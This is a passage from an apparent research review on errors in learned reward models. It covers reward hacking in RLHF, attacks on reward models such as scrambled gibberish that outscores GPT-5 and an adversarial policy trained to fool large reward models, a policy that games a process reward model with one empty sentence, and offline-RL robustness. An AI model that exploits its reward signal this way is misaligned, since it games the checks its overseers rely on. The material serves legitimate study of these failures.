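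Some of these errors existed before the policies changed. On the starting models' responses, the Qwen-based reward model already scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The true reward was clearly lower for answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion, but neither reward model reliably distinguished them from answers that did not. The policies' tendency to follow such suggestions hardly changed during training. This fits the results with robots, where training spreads an overrated behaviour when that behaviour scores higher than the one it replaces.

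Other errors became important only as the policies changed. On the starting Qwen model's responses, the Llama-based reward model scored answers with invented details no differently from other answers. On the trained policy's responses, it scored evasive answers about half a standard deviation higher. When the policy and reward model were both Qwen models, formatting such as bulleted lists accounted for 35% of the unmatched gain at step 600. Formatting contributed nothing at step 100, or when the researchers chose the best of 256 responses from the starting model. With another combination of policy and reward model, the average response grew from 218 to 847 tokens.

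These later errors are more likely to be extrapolation errors, because they appeared in responses unlike those in the training comparisons, which came from the starting models. But limited coverage could also partly explain the bias toward invented details. Although the responses that revealed this bias came from the starting models, the training prompts rarely included questions that have no answer.

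## Is training a policy on a learned reward a search for adversarial inputs?

An *adversarial input* is an input, found by search, on which a network gives a badly wrong output. The best-known examples are photographs altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make an image classifier name the wrong object. Training a policy on a learned reward is also a search for inputs, in this case ones that the reward network scores highly. Several researchers have therefore argued that it will find adversarial inputs even when nobody intends an attack.

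The evidence supports calling policy training a search for adversarial inputs, but only in a limited sense. Ordinary training finds and exploits serious errors in the reward network, though usually less extreme ones than a deliberate attack finds, because a language model starts from sensible text and training mostly explores text close to it.

### Who makes the comparison

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) was an early warning that adversarial examples in a reward network could create "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal. The warning appears near the end, where the post considers learning a reward from many similar games. The boat-racing program for which the post is best known was trained on the game's own score, not a learned reward.

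Gleave and McLean (2023) generalized this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. They consider any setup in which one machine learning system helps to train or check another. A reward network is one such helper. If the helper's output is the training signal, exploiting the helper is part of the training objective. The adversary may be just the procedure that adjusts the policy's weights, so it doesn't have to be clever or hostile.

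They rate the incentive to exploit the helper as high in reinforcement learning on a learned reward and low in imitation learning. An imitating policy only has to match its demonstrations, and the nearest thing to an exploit is copying them too literally. The ratings are judgments, not measurements.

### Two searches side by side

Let *x* be an input to the reward network, such as a prompt with a response. A standard adversarial attack starts from a given *x* and looks for a small change δ that raises the output:

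$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} r_\theta(x + \delta).$$

Policy training adjusts the policy π to raise the average output over everything the policy produces:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\,[\,r_\theta(x)\,].$$

An adversarial attack searches only within a distance ε of its starting input, whereas policy training can search anywhere the policy can reach. When ε is tiny, the true reward barely changes within that distance, so a large rise in the learned reward must be an error. Policy training has no such guarantee, because a response with a very high score may be a very good response.

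Policy training and adversarial search both choose inputs by their scores, which can change the score much more than random variation does. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If every input changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.3. If every input changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 10. A network can therefore look much more stable in random tests than it is under search. The adversarially altered digits, which were an exception to the drift toward a constant, are an example.

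### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The gibberish experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much difference the search makes. A language model normally writes fluent text, so it would rarely try gibberish. The researchers therefore put a fixed scrambling step between the attacking model and the reward model, replacing each *token* (a numbered piece of text) with a different one. The attacking model wrote ordinary language, the reward model received nonsense, and the attacking model was rewarded with the resulting score.

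In one version, the scrambling came from looking up one model's token numbers in another model's vocabulary. In the other, the researchers shuffled the vocabulary at random. Training was otherwise standard reinforcement learning on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, without a KL penalty. The attacking model received only the reward model's scores, not its weights or gradients.

The researchers attacked two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama-based model had come first on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models pick the better response. The table gives average scores and, in brackets, the share of responses that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

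| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1%) |
| Optimized gibberish, mismatched vocabulary | 33.64 (97.6%) | 16.86 (97.9%) |
| Optimized gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 (100%) | 14.81 (92.9%) |

The random tokens scored badly on both reward models, so unfamiliarity alone does not earn a high reward. Scrambling alone didn't earn one either. Before training, the responses with a shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, below the random tokens, and only 9 of 800 beat GPT-5. Training then raised the average by 62 points.

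The high scores could also depend on scoring the whole response. With the mismatched vocabulary, the first 1,792 tokens of a response averaged about 7 on the Llama-based reward model, while the full 2,048 tokens averaged more than 30. Testing that model on random text, or even on long extracts from the high-scoring gibberish, would not have revealed the problem.

These results prove that ordinary reinforcement learning can find such inputs. They leave open whether a policy would do so in normal use, because the scrambling removed the policy's fluency and the researchers had switched off the KL penalty.

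### An adversarial policy that writes readable text

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, left the language unscrambled. They trained an adversarial policy against a target reward model *R*<sub>1</sub> with the help of a second reward model *R*<sub>2</sub>. The policy's own reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* was

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),$$

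and something lower otherwise. The threshold *T*(*x*) is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's responses to that prompt, and λ is usually greater than 1. The adversary therefore looks for responses that the target rates above average and the second model rates very low. The assumption is that such a response is probably bad and that the target is the model in error.

In a test that used a gold reward model as the true reward, an attack counted as a success only if the target scored the response above the starting policy's average and the true reward was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The adversarial policy succeeded on 93% of its training prompts and on all the new prompts.

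An ordinary policy trained on the target for three times the length that gave the best results met the same standard on only 3% of training prompts and 1% of new ones. Its responses were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

They then attacked three well-known reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Here an attack counted as successful if human judges preferred an ordinary response to the one the reward model scored higher. The adversarial policy succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, and the overtrained ordinary policy in 20%, 24% and 18%. The judges saw only about 50 pairs per method, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

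The three reward models had different weaknesses. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model worked weakly or not at all on the others.

These comparisons are the best evidence that ordinary training is a weaker search than a deliberate attack. The two policies had the same kind of starting point and training, and differed mainly in their rewards. Ordinary training rewards a high-scoring response whether it is good or bad, whereas the adversary's reward is higher when the second reward model gives the response a low score. Giving the two reward models equal weight in the adversary's reward reduced its success rate in the gold-model test from 93% to 16%.

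### When ordinary training succeeds and the attack fails

An ordinary policy can also find an error that a deliberate attack misses. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studied *process reward models*, which score the individual steps of a solution rather than only the final answer. It used three that score mathematical reasoning: two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion.

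The attack started with flawed solutions to eight problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It used the reward model's gradients to choose up to 100 extra tokens that would raise the average score. The flawed reasoning stayed in place, so any increase was undeserved.

| Reward model | Score before | Score with 100 tokens | New problems, before | New problems, with the same tokens |
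|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The attack worked very well on the smallest model, hardly at all on the larger Skywork model, and not at all on the Qwen model. Tiwari and colleagues think the attack failed on the Qwen model because a solution gets the score of its worst step, so raising one step's score doesn't help if another step still scores low.

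The tokens that worked on the smallest model were also robust to small changes. When the researchers varied them slightly, the surrounding region that still scored highly was 2.2 times as large as the one around 100 random tokens.

The researchers then trained a small language model on competition problems, with a process reward model's score as its only reward. With the smallest Skywork model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the policy never solved more than 4% of the problems. With the Qwen model, the score reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematics and therefore no mistakes, so even the lowest-scoring step received a high score.

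The attack failed on the Qwen model because the attack had to keep the flawed solution in the text, while the policy could leave it out. A policy that can write something entirely different may easily exploit a reward network even if the network resists every small change to a given input.

A second result shows that tests on ordinary inputs can miss weaknesses that training finds. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by an average of only 0.02. But rephrasing solutions from the policy trained on the smaller Skywork model lowered their average score from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy had scored 0.25, so 43% of the gain from training depended on the wording. The comparison is loose because the two tests used reward models of different sizes, but a large difference is what one would expect if training had selected the wording for its effect on the score.

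### Does a KL penalty keep the search narrow?

The strongest objection to the adversarial view is that developers don't let a policy search freely. They start from a fluent language model and penalize KL divergence from it. By the exp(*r*/λ) rule from the drawer task, where λ is the strength of the penalty, a response with starting probability *p* becomes common only when its score exceeds that of the other responses, if those all score about the same, by roughly

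$$\lambda \ln(1/p).$$

If λ = 0.05, a fluent sentence that the starting model would write with probability e<sup>−20</sup> needs an advantage of 1 point, while a string of gibberish with probability e<sup>−1340</sup> needs 67 points.

The second probability, about e<sup>−1340</sup>, is what the starting model gave to the best token sequence Kwa and colleagues found when they searched for high scores on an open reward model with 7 billion parameters. If a policy produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved as before, its KL divergence would be 13.4, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. Best-of-*n* sampling has the same KL divergence when it picks the highest-scoring of 1.7 million ordinary responses. A policy under a KL penalty therefore has much better ways to raise its score than writing this gibberish.

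The KL penalty has helped in experiments. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the penalty worked fairly well for policies with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but that gradient regularization, another restraint on training, worked better, especially when the reward model was weak.

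However, the penalty has a drawback. *ODIN* (2024) describes language models that learned to write increasingly long answers because the reward model scored longer answers higher. A stronger penalty stopped this, but it also kept the policy close to its starting point and made its answers less likely to win comparisons with others.

The KL penalty is also much less effective against errors in fluent text. A language model might well write an empty sentence that promises a solution even without reward training, so making such sentences common adds little KL divergence. The same is true of the invented details that some reward models scored above honest uncertainty. The objection therefore holds for gibberish but only partly for readable exploits.

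The need for a KL penalty is evidence that reward models are exploitable. Gleave and McLean argue that developers need the penalty because reward models for language score some gibberish too highly, even after several rounds of new training data. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* retrained the reward model to score unfamiliar responses more conservatively and found that policies then did better without a KL penalty than with one. This suggests that the penalty had mainly been keeping policies from exploiting the reward model's errors.

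A robot's policy usually doesn't start with anything equivalent to fluency, but physics limits the states it can reach. An attacker with a digital image can change each pixel separately, whereas a robot can only change what its camera sees by moving itself or other objects. This rules out most of the inputs that an image attack would use, but it didn't rule out the spinning arm in Reacher, which needed only a joint speed that the motors could produce.

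### Does it matter that the policy learns only from scores?

The best-known attacks on image classifiers calculate how the output changes with each pixel and follow that gradient. A policy in ordinary reinforcement learning tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts. This trial and error might seem too imprecise to find adversarial inputs.

The usual training rule shows why it doesn't need a gradient through the reward network's input. If φ stands for the policy's weights and *b* for an average score, then

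$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x) - b)\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(x)\big].$$

The reward enters this formula only as a number. Responses that score above *b* become more probable and the others less probable. With enough samples, the policy moves in the direction that raises the learned reward, without using any information about the reward network's internals.

Training can also start from responses that score poorly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the attacking model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Early on, a response that scored −15 could be reinforced because its group averaged −18. Many small improvements led to scores above 40. The policy received only scores, yet it succeeded against the Qwen process reward model, which had resisted a search with full access to its gradients. This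 is clear evidence that lacking access to a reward model's gradients does not make a policy safe.

Learning from scores affects which errors a policy finds, since training can only reinforce what the policy has tried. The policy can reach an error gradually if each step toward it scores a little better than the last. It will miss an isolated error surrounded by low scores unless it happens to produce that exact response. A gradient search can also miss such an error, but starting from many varied points makes this less likely.

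Some policies may not need trial and error to find errors in a learned reward. Many robot control algorithms improve an action by following a gradient through a learned value network. A policy that plans ahead could also compare many actions in its world model and carry out only the one with the highest predicted score. People might then first see it exploit an error when doing so causes harm, with no earlier attempts to correct. The attacks on language reward models do not test this, because their policies had to send every candidate to the reward model for a score.

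### Will better reward models be robust anyway?

Adversarial inputs may exist only because current networks are not very good. If so, they should become rarer as reward models improve, and there is some evidence for this. The gradient attack by Tiwari and colleagues had much less effect on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model than on the 1.5-billion-parameter one. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, exploitation was less common with the most accurate reward model. Gleave and McLean note that image classifiers are harder to attack when they are first trained on more general data.

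But better reward models are not necessarily robust. Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial policy fooled a reward model with 340 billion parameters in 79% of cases. The reward model that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers had been the most accurate on a leading benchmark. Such benchmarks test a reward model on responses that nobody has optimized against it, so they don't measure how well it resists search. All the models in these attacks were openly available, so the results are only indirect evidence about the larger private models that leading companies use.

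Go programs are a useful comparison because they have to withstand opponents who are trying to beat them. Gleave and McLean describe an attack on KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. An adversary trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo won 97% of its games against it. KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move. This was enough to defeat the first version of the adversary, but a later version still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions. KataGo was far better than humans on average, but this did not protect it from an opponent trained to find its weaknesses.

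Making a network robust may also make it less accurate. In 2022, an image classifier defended by one of the best methods that offer a mathematical guarantee classified 84% of ordinary photographs correctly, an accuracy undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier. Gleave and McLean gave a 35% chance that nobody would ever solve the problem of adversarial inputs.

Training reward models specifically against attacks has worked better than waiting for them to improve in general. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to a reward model's training data, each with an adversarial response labeled as worse than an ordinary one. They needed no new human judgments, because their attacks succeeded often enough that they could assume the adversarial response was worse. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again, and after two rounds of this procedure their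 attack no longer worked.

The retrained reward models were also better for ordinary policy training. Policies kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the test with a gold reward model, the highest true reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that true reward declined more slowly. The procedure used about three times as much compute as conventional training, and adding many more than 1,000 examples made the policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

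These results partly support the adversarial view, because removing the errors that the attack found delayed the decline. That would not have happened if those errors were unrelated to the ones that ordinary training finds. The results don't show that the retrained models were robust in general. The attack depends on two reward models disagreeing, so it cannot find an error that both share. The researchers also did not try a different kind of search, such as one not restricted to readable language.

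A reward model may not need to be robust everywhere, though. If people keep judging the policy's latest responses, the model only has to be accurate about what the policy does now and might do soon. Fixing its weaknesses then takes more judgments, and exploits are temporary, as they were in the Atari experiments. Gleave and McLean agree that this feedback helps, but point out that a policy may exploit an error faster than people can correct it, or may learn to mislead the people themselves. The outcome depends on how many judgments it takes to remove an error. For at least one kind of attack, the figure of two rounds of about 1,000 examples is encouraging.

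### Do policies have to aim for a high score?

Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, raise a different objection. They consider an agent that proposes plans and a *grader* that evaluates them. If the agent's goal is a high evaluation, a plan that fools the grader into giving one fully achieves that goal. The grader must therefore not be fooled by any plan the agent could think of. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are already 10<sup>20</sup> plans.

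They argue that this difficulty comes from the design and that alignment doesn't require it. They compare two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares about working hard, and the other cares only about what the mother would rate as hard work. The children behave alike while they are young, but as they grow more capable, only the second has a reason to look for flaws in the mother's judgment. Likewise, an agent that wanted to make diamonds, rather than to get a high estimate of how many it would make, would have no reason to look for plans that inflate the estimate.

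The argument is persuasive for agents that plan. An agent that deliberately searches for the inputs a reward network scores highest would be a much stronger adversary than any policy in the experiments above, and it seems wise not to build one. Turner and Baker do not claim that the alternative is safe in itself, since an agent that acquires bad values will act on them.

However, their essay is about what a trained agent wants and explicitly leaves aside the use of a grader during training. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward makes high-scoring behaviour more probable whatever the policy wants, if anything. A policy that first learned to value the right thing could still change if further training rewarded something else. Errors in the reward network can also shape the agent's values. If the network overrates glass, for example, the agent may come to value glass as well as diamonds,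 and it would then pursue glass without trying to fool anyone.

The experiments fit this distinction between a policy's goals and the behavior its training selects. The small language model that answered every competition problem with an empty sentence probably had no plan to deceive its reward model. It produced such a sentence at some point, the reward model gave it a high score, and training made it more likely until the policy wrote nothing else.

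## When is extrapolation useful or harmless?

Policies trained on a learned reward can do well for different reasons. In some tasks, the reward network stays accurate well outside its training data, and a policy can use it to outperform every demonstration. In others, the learned reward is badly wrong, but the training algorithm keeps the policy close enough to the data that it still does well. The two cases can look the same on a benchmark, even though the learned reward is accurate only in the first.

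### Better than the best demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so a policy trained on that reward is unlikely to outperform them. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which instead uses demonstrations ranked from worst to best. T-REX trains a reward network with the Bradley-Terry formula to give higher total reward to higher-ranked demonstrations, then freezes the network and trains a policy on its rewards.

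The demonstrations came from versions of a learning program saved at intervals as it improved. For each of eight Atari games, the researchers used 12 of the program's attempts, and for most games they cut these into 6,000 pairs of short clips. They hid the on-screen score and number of lives so that the network couldn't use them. For three simulated robots, they used between 9 and 40 of the program's worst attempts.

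In the poorest set of demonstrations for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the best demonstration covered a distance of 12.5, and the T-REX policy trained on that set covered 46.9. With better demonstrations, the best one covered 89.9 and the T-REX policy covered 143.4. A policy trained on the true reward reached 199. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, T-REX raised the distance from 3.7 to 15.1, close to the 15.9 reached with the true reward. T-REX also beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, although the game scores are for the best of three training runs.

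Brown and colleagues also plotted predicted return against true return for attempts much better than any demonstration. In HalfCheetah, Hopper and five of the games, the predictions kept rising with the true return beyond the range of the demonstrations. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which had not happened in any demonstration. The correlation was weaker for Pong, Q*bert, Hero and a four-legged robot called Ant.

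### Trends that continue and trends that don't

Extrapolation probably worked for HalfCheetah because the trend in the training data continues outside it. The robot's true reward rises linearly with forward speed, which suits a ReLU network because it extrapolates in straight lines. The reward also falls with the square of the effort, but the researchers added that penalty to the learned reward by hand, so the network didn't have to extrapolate it.

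In Pong, as in Reacher, a trend in the training data reverses outside it. The program lost all 12 demonstration games, the closest by 6 points. Better losing players usually hold out longer, so long games probably ranked higher. T-REX learned a reward that favors long games without a clear winner, but a strong player wins quickly.

T-REX scored 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. With recordings of human beginners as demonstrations, it beat the best human in three of five games, but it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge and less than half the best human score in Ms Pacman. All three games involve a maze and several competing goals, so a trend in early play may be a poor guide to what to do later. T-REX also failed in Ant when the demonstrations were better, covering a distance of 7.3 when the best demonstration covered 54.6.

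A follow-up paper has a theory of when a policy can outperform its demonstrator. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, consider a reward that is a weighted sum of features. They prove that the policy is certain to do better if

$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert \epsilon \rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

*J*\* is the best possible true return and *J*<sub>D</sub> is the demonstrator's average return. The term ε<sub>Φ</sub> measures how much the policy's behaviour differs from the best policy's, and ‖ε‖<sub>∞</sub> is the learned reward's largest error in any state. If that error is 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 10, so the demonstrator's average must be more than 10 below the best possible return. A worse demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet. But the largest error could be in a state outside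 the training data, so nobody can check the condition from that data alone.

The same paper explains that rankings help because each comparison rules out all feature weights that would reverse it. If the comparisons are random, each one eliminates about half of the wrong rewards that remain, so seven eliminate about 99%. Real comparisons are not random in this sense, and comparing slow runs with slower ones can't show whether very fast runs are good.

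### Rankings made with noise

Ranking demonstrations takes time, so the follow-up paper introduced D-REX, which ranks them automatically. D-REX first trains a policy to copy unranked demonstrations. It then replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones and ranks the resulting behaviour by noise level, assuming that more noise means worse behaviour. The remaining steps are the same as in T-REX.

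Brown and colleagues found that performance fell almost steadily as the noise increased, as they had assumed, in two robot tasks and seven Atari games. In the best of three runs, D-REX policies beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. In HalfCheetah, the return rose from 188 to 973. The exception was Pong, where the policy lost by 9.5 points on average although the best demonstration had won by 14.

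Predicted and true returns again correlated fairly well in most tasks, including on attempts better than the demonstrations. These attempts came from policies trained on the true reward, so they test the network on good play, not on the states that a policy would reach by maximizing the learned reward. In some games, a policy trained on the learned reward did find an error that let it collect small rewards indefinitely by staying at the start screen. The researchers prevented this by adding recordings of a player who does nothing, ranked below everything else.

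According to *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), adding noise may not steadily worsen behaviour in more complex tasks, so the automatic rankings could be wrong there.

### How much of this was just staying alive?

A policy can do well in many games simply by surviving. Both studies passed the learned game rewards through a function that made them all positive, so a policy earned reward at every step. The D-REX paper therefore also trained a policy on a constant reward of 1 per step. The table compares average game scores.

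| Game | Best T-REX demonstration | T-REX policy | Best D-REX demonstration | D-REX policy | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

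Policies trained on the constant reward outscored the best D-REX demonstration in three games. They also outscored the best T-REX demonstration in five of the seven games where T-REX succeeded, though only narrowly in Pong and Space Invaders. Beating the demonstrator is therefore weak evidence of good extrapolation in these games. This may also explain why the T-REX policy for Q*bert scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration even though its reward network extrapolated poorly. That policy scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

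Enduro and Seaquest are much better evidence. In both games a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing, so the policy learned nothing useful from the constant reward. HalfCheetah is also good evidence, because its episodes always have the same length and the effort penalty alone did not make the robot run.

### Offline benchmarks with the rewards removed

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found the same problem in offline learning. They replaced the reward at every step in datasets from D4RL, a popular collection of recorded datasets, with either zero or the dataset's average. They then trained policies on the altered data and measured the policies' true return.

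The altered rewards often did about as well as the true one. On data from a mediocre HalfCheetah policy, the average return was 4,096 with the true reward, 3,984 with the average reward and 3,898 with zero reward. On similar Hopper data, the return was 1,193 with the average reward and 1,152 with the true reward. The researchers measured the share of the true reward's advantage over the worst alternative that was lost without it. This loss reached 20% in only five of 17 tasks. Some near-ties were between poor policies, though. On the expert HalfCheetah data, all three rewards gave returns of only about 500.

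The algorithm behind these figures, advantage-weighted regression, shows how this can happen. It trains the policy π to copy recorded actions, but gives some of them more weight:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\left[\log \pi(a|s)\, \exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big)\right].$$

Here *A* is how much the return after the action exceeded the usual return for that state, and β controls how strongly *A* affects the weights. If every reward is zero, *A* is zero, all weights are 1, and the policy copies the data. Copying is enough if the data come from an expert. If the reward is a positive constant, longer recordings have higher returns and get more weight. When recordings end because the robot fell, their length indicates which behaviour was good.

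### Why wrong rewards can produce good policies

Copying the data can't explain why some policies trained with a wrong reward outperform that data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found many such policies. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, using D4RL and Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. Besides the true reward, they used zero rewards, random rewards and the true reward with its sign reversed. The table gives some of their D4RL results, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

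| Data | Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre policy | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert policies | CQL | 75.2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
| Walker2d, mediocre policy | CQL | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |

Hopper's true reward includes a bonus for every step it stays upright, so the reversed reward favours falling over at once. Yet in the top row, the policy trained on the reversed reward stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of a possible 1,000. The policy that produced the data averaged 457 steps and scored 44.3.

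Li and colleagues explain this by the caution built into offline algorithms, which they call pessimism. Because such an algorithm can't test an unfamiliar action, it assumes that actions leading outside the data will turn out badly. The researchers prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{while staying inside the support},$$

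where *r̃* is the reward in the data, right or wrong. In the tests with wrong rewards, they had removed the moments when Hopper fell, so falling meant leaving the data. Suppose the reversed reward is −3 per step and γ = 0.99. Staying upright forever then has a value of −300. If the algorithm assigns −600 to anything outside the data, falling is still the worse choice, even though it would end the penalties.

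Pessimism produces a good policy only if the behaviours that remain inside the data are good. The researchers call this a positive data bias. It can arise because an expert collected the data, or because bad attempts end early and only good ones continue. Offline learning can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data have this bias.

The failures in the table fit the explanation. The second Hopper dataset contains many policies, so there are good and bad ways to stay inside it, and the reward has to distinguish them. More varied data can therefore make an offline policy more sensitive to reward errors. HalfCheetah lacks the bias because it never falls, so all its recordings have the same length. Walker2d has the bias, but CQL couldn't use it, although ATAC generally could.

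The results with wrong rewards look somewhat better than they would in practice. For each dataset and each wrong reward, the researchers tried several settings, such as degrees of pessimism, and kept the one with the best true score, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), a later medical study, found similar robustness. It trained an offline controller on patients' preferences and reversed the reward labels on part of the data. Performance got significantly worse only when all the labels were wrong. The paper suggests pessimism as a possible reason, since the demonstrator who produced the data was probably also aiming for good glucose control.

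This protection can prevent useful extrapolation. The HalfCheetah policy trained with T-REX ran almost four times as far as its best demonstration, which a strictly pessimistic algorithm would have prevented. Pessimism also preserves faults in the data. Li and colleagues warn that relabeling a socially biased dataset with a better reward may not remove the bias from the policy. Pessimism gives no protection in the Atari experiments with frozen reward networks, where the policy was free to explore.

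### What a benchmark score can show

A good score on an offline benchmark does not show that a reward network extrapolates well. The policy may have succeeded because the algorithm kept it inside good data, in which case the network's outputs elsewhere hardly mattered. This caveat applies to tests such as those in *SR-Reward*, which replaces the rewards in D4RL datasets with learned rewards and judges the learned rewards by the resulting policies.

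Li and colleagues recommend also training each algorithm on wrong rewards. They estimate a dataset's bias as

$$\frac{J^*}{J^* - J_{\text{worst}}},$$

where *J*<sub>worst</sub> is the lowest true return among policies trained on the zero, random and reversed rewards. If *J*\* is 100, the Hopper data from one mediocre policy get about 12 and the data from many policies about 2. A good score means much more on the second dataset.

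Another option is to compare the learned and true rewards. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports their correlation as well as the policy's return. It trains the reward on 100 to 500 labeled pairs and measures the correlation over the full offline dataset. This tests whether the reward generalizes to unlabeled recordings in the dataset, but not whether it generalizes to states outside it.

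Shin and colleagues designed tasks that a policy can't learn from a constant reward. In one, they recorded a cart with a hinged pole while it moved at random, and trained a reward network on comparisons of these recordings. The resulting policy kept the pole balanced and in view for 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings. In another, a policy learned to circle a maze although no recording contained a full circle. The learned reward clearly mattered, but may not have had to extrapolate far, because the policies could combine pieces of recorded behaviour in a new order. Testing extrapolation requires true rewards for states outside the data, preferably states reached by a policy that was free to maximize the learned reward.

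## Which architectures, inputs and data make extrapolation worse?

In simulation, Tien and colleagues trained policies to maximize a learned reward and then scored the results with the true reward. They changed one factor at a time, such as the network's inputs, its size or the quality of the labels. Several of these changes barely affected accuracy on held-out comparisons but strongly affected the policy.

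### Accurate networks and bad policies

The main experiment used three tasks: Reacher, the feeding robot, and Itch Scratching, in which a robot arm scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units learned the reward from 52,326 correctly labeled comparisons. Its inputs included everything the true reward depends on. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and averaged the results over three runs. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward.

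| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so the networks were wrong about these policies and the failures weren't caused by reinforcement learning stopping short of the best behaviour. In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the network trained on the full set of comparisons ranked the policies correctly, and the reinforcement learning fell short. The learned reward was 816 for the good policy and 191 for the policy trained on that reward. Tien and colleagues think this network did well because HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward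 speed, which was one of the inputs. T-REX succeeded on the same robot.

To find out why the Reacher arm spun, the researchers measured the slope of the learned reward with respect to each input. The slopes for joint speed were positive but small, so they reverse few comparisons at the speeds in the data. Held-out accuracy therefore stays high, even though a policy can gain a lot of learned reward by spinning much faster. The network also had the wrong slope for one component of the distance to the target, and it mostly rewarded torque at the second joint, which it should have penalized.

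The feeding robot's network failed in the same way as the one-dimensional network that learned *x* where the true reward was −|*x*|. It used the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance, so its slope stayed almost the same on both sides of the mouth. The Itch Scratching network learned a signed difference too. It also rewarded movement of two arm joints, so the policy turned the last part of the arm in circles near the itch.

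### Irrelevant inputs

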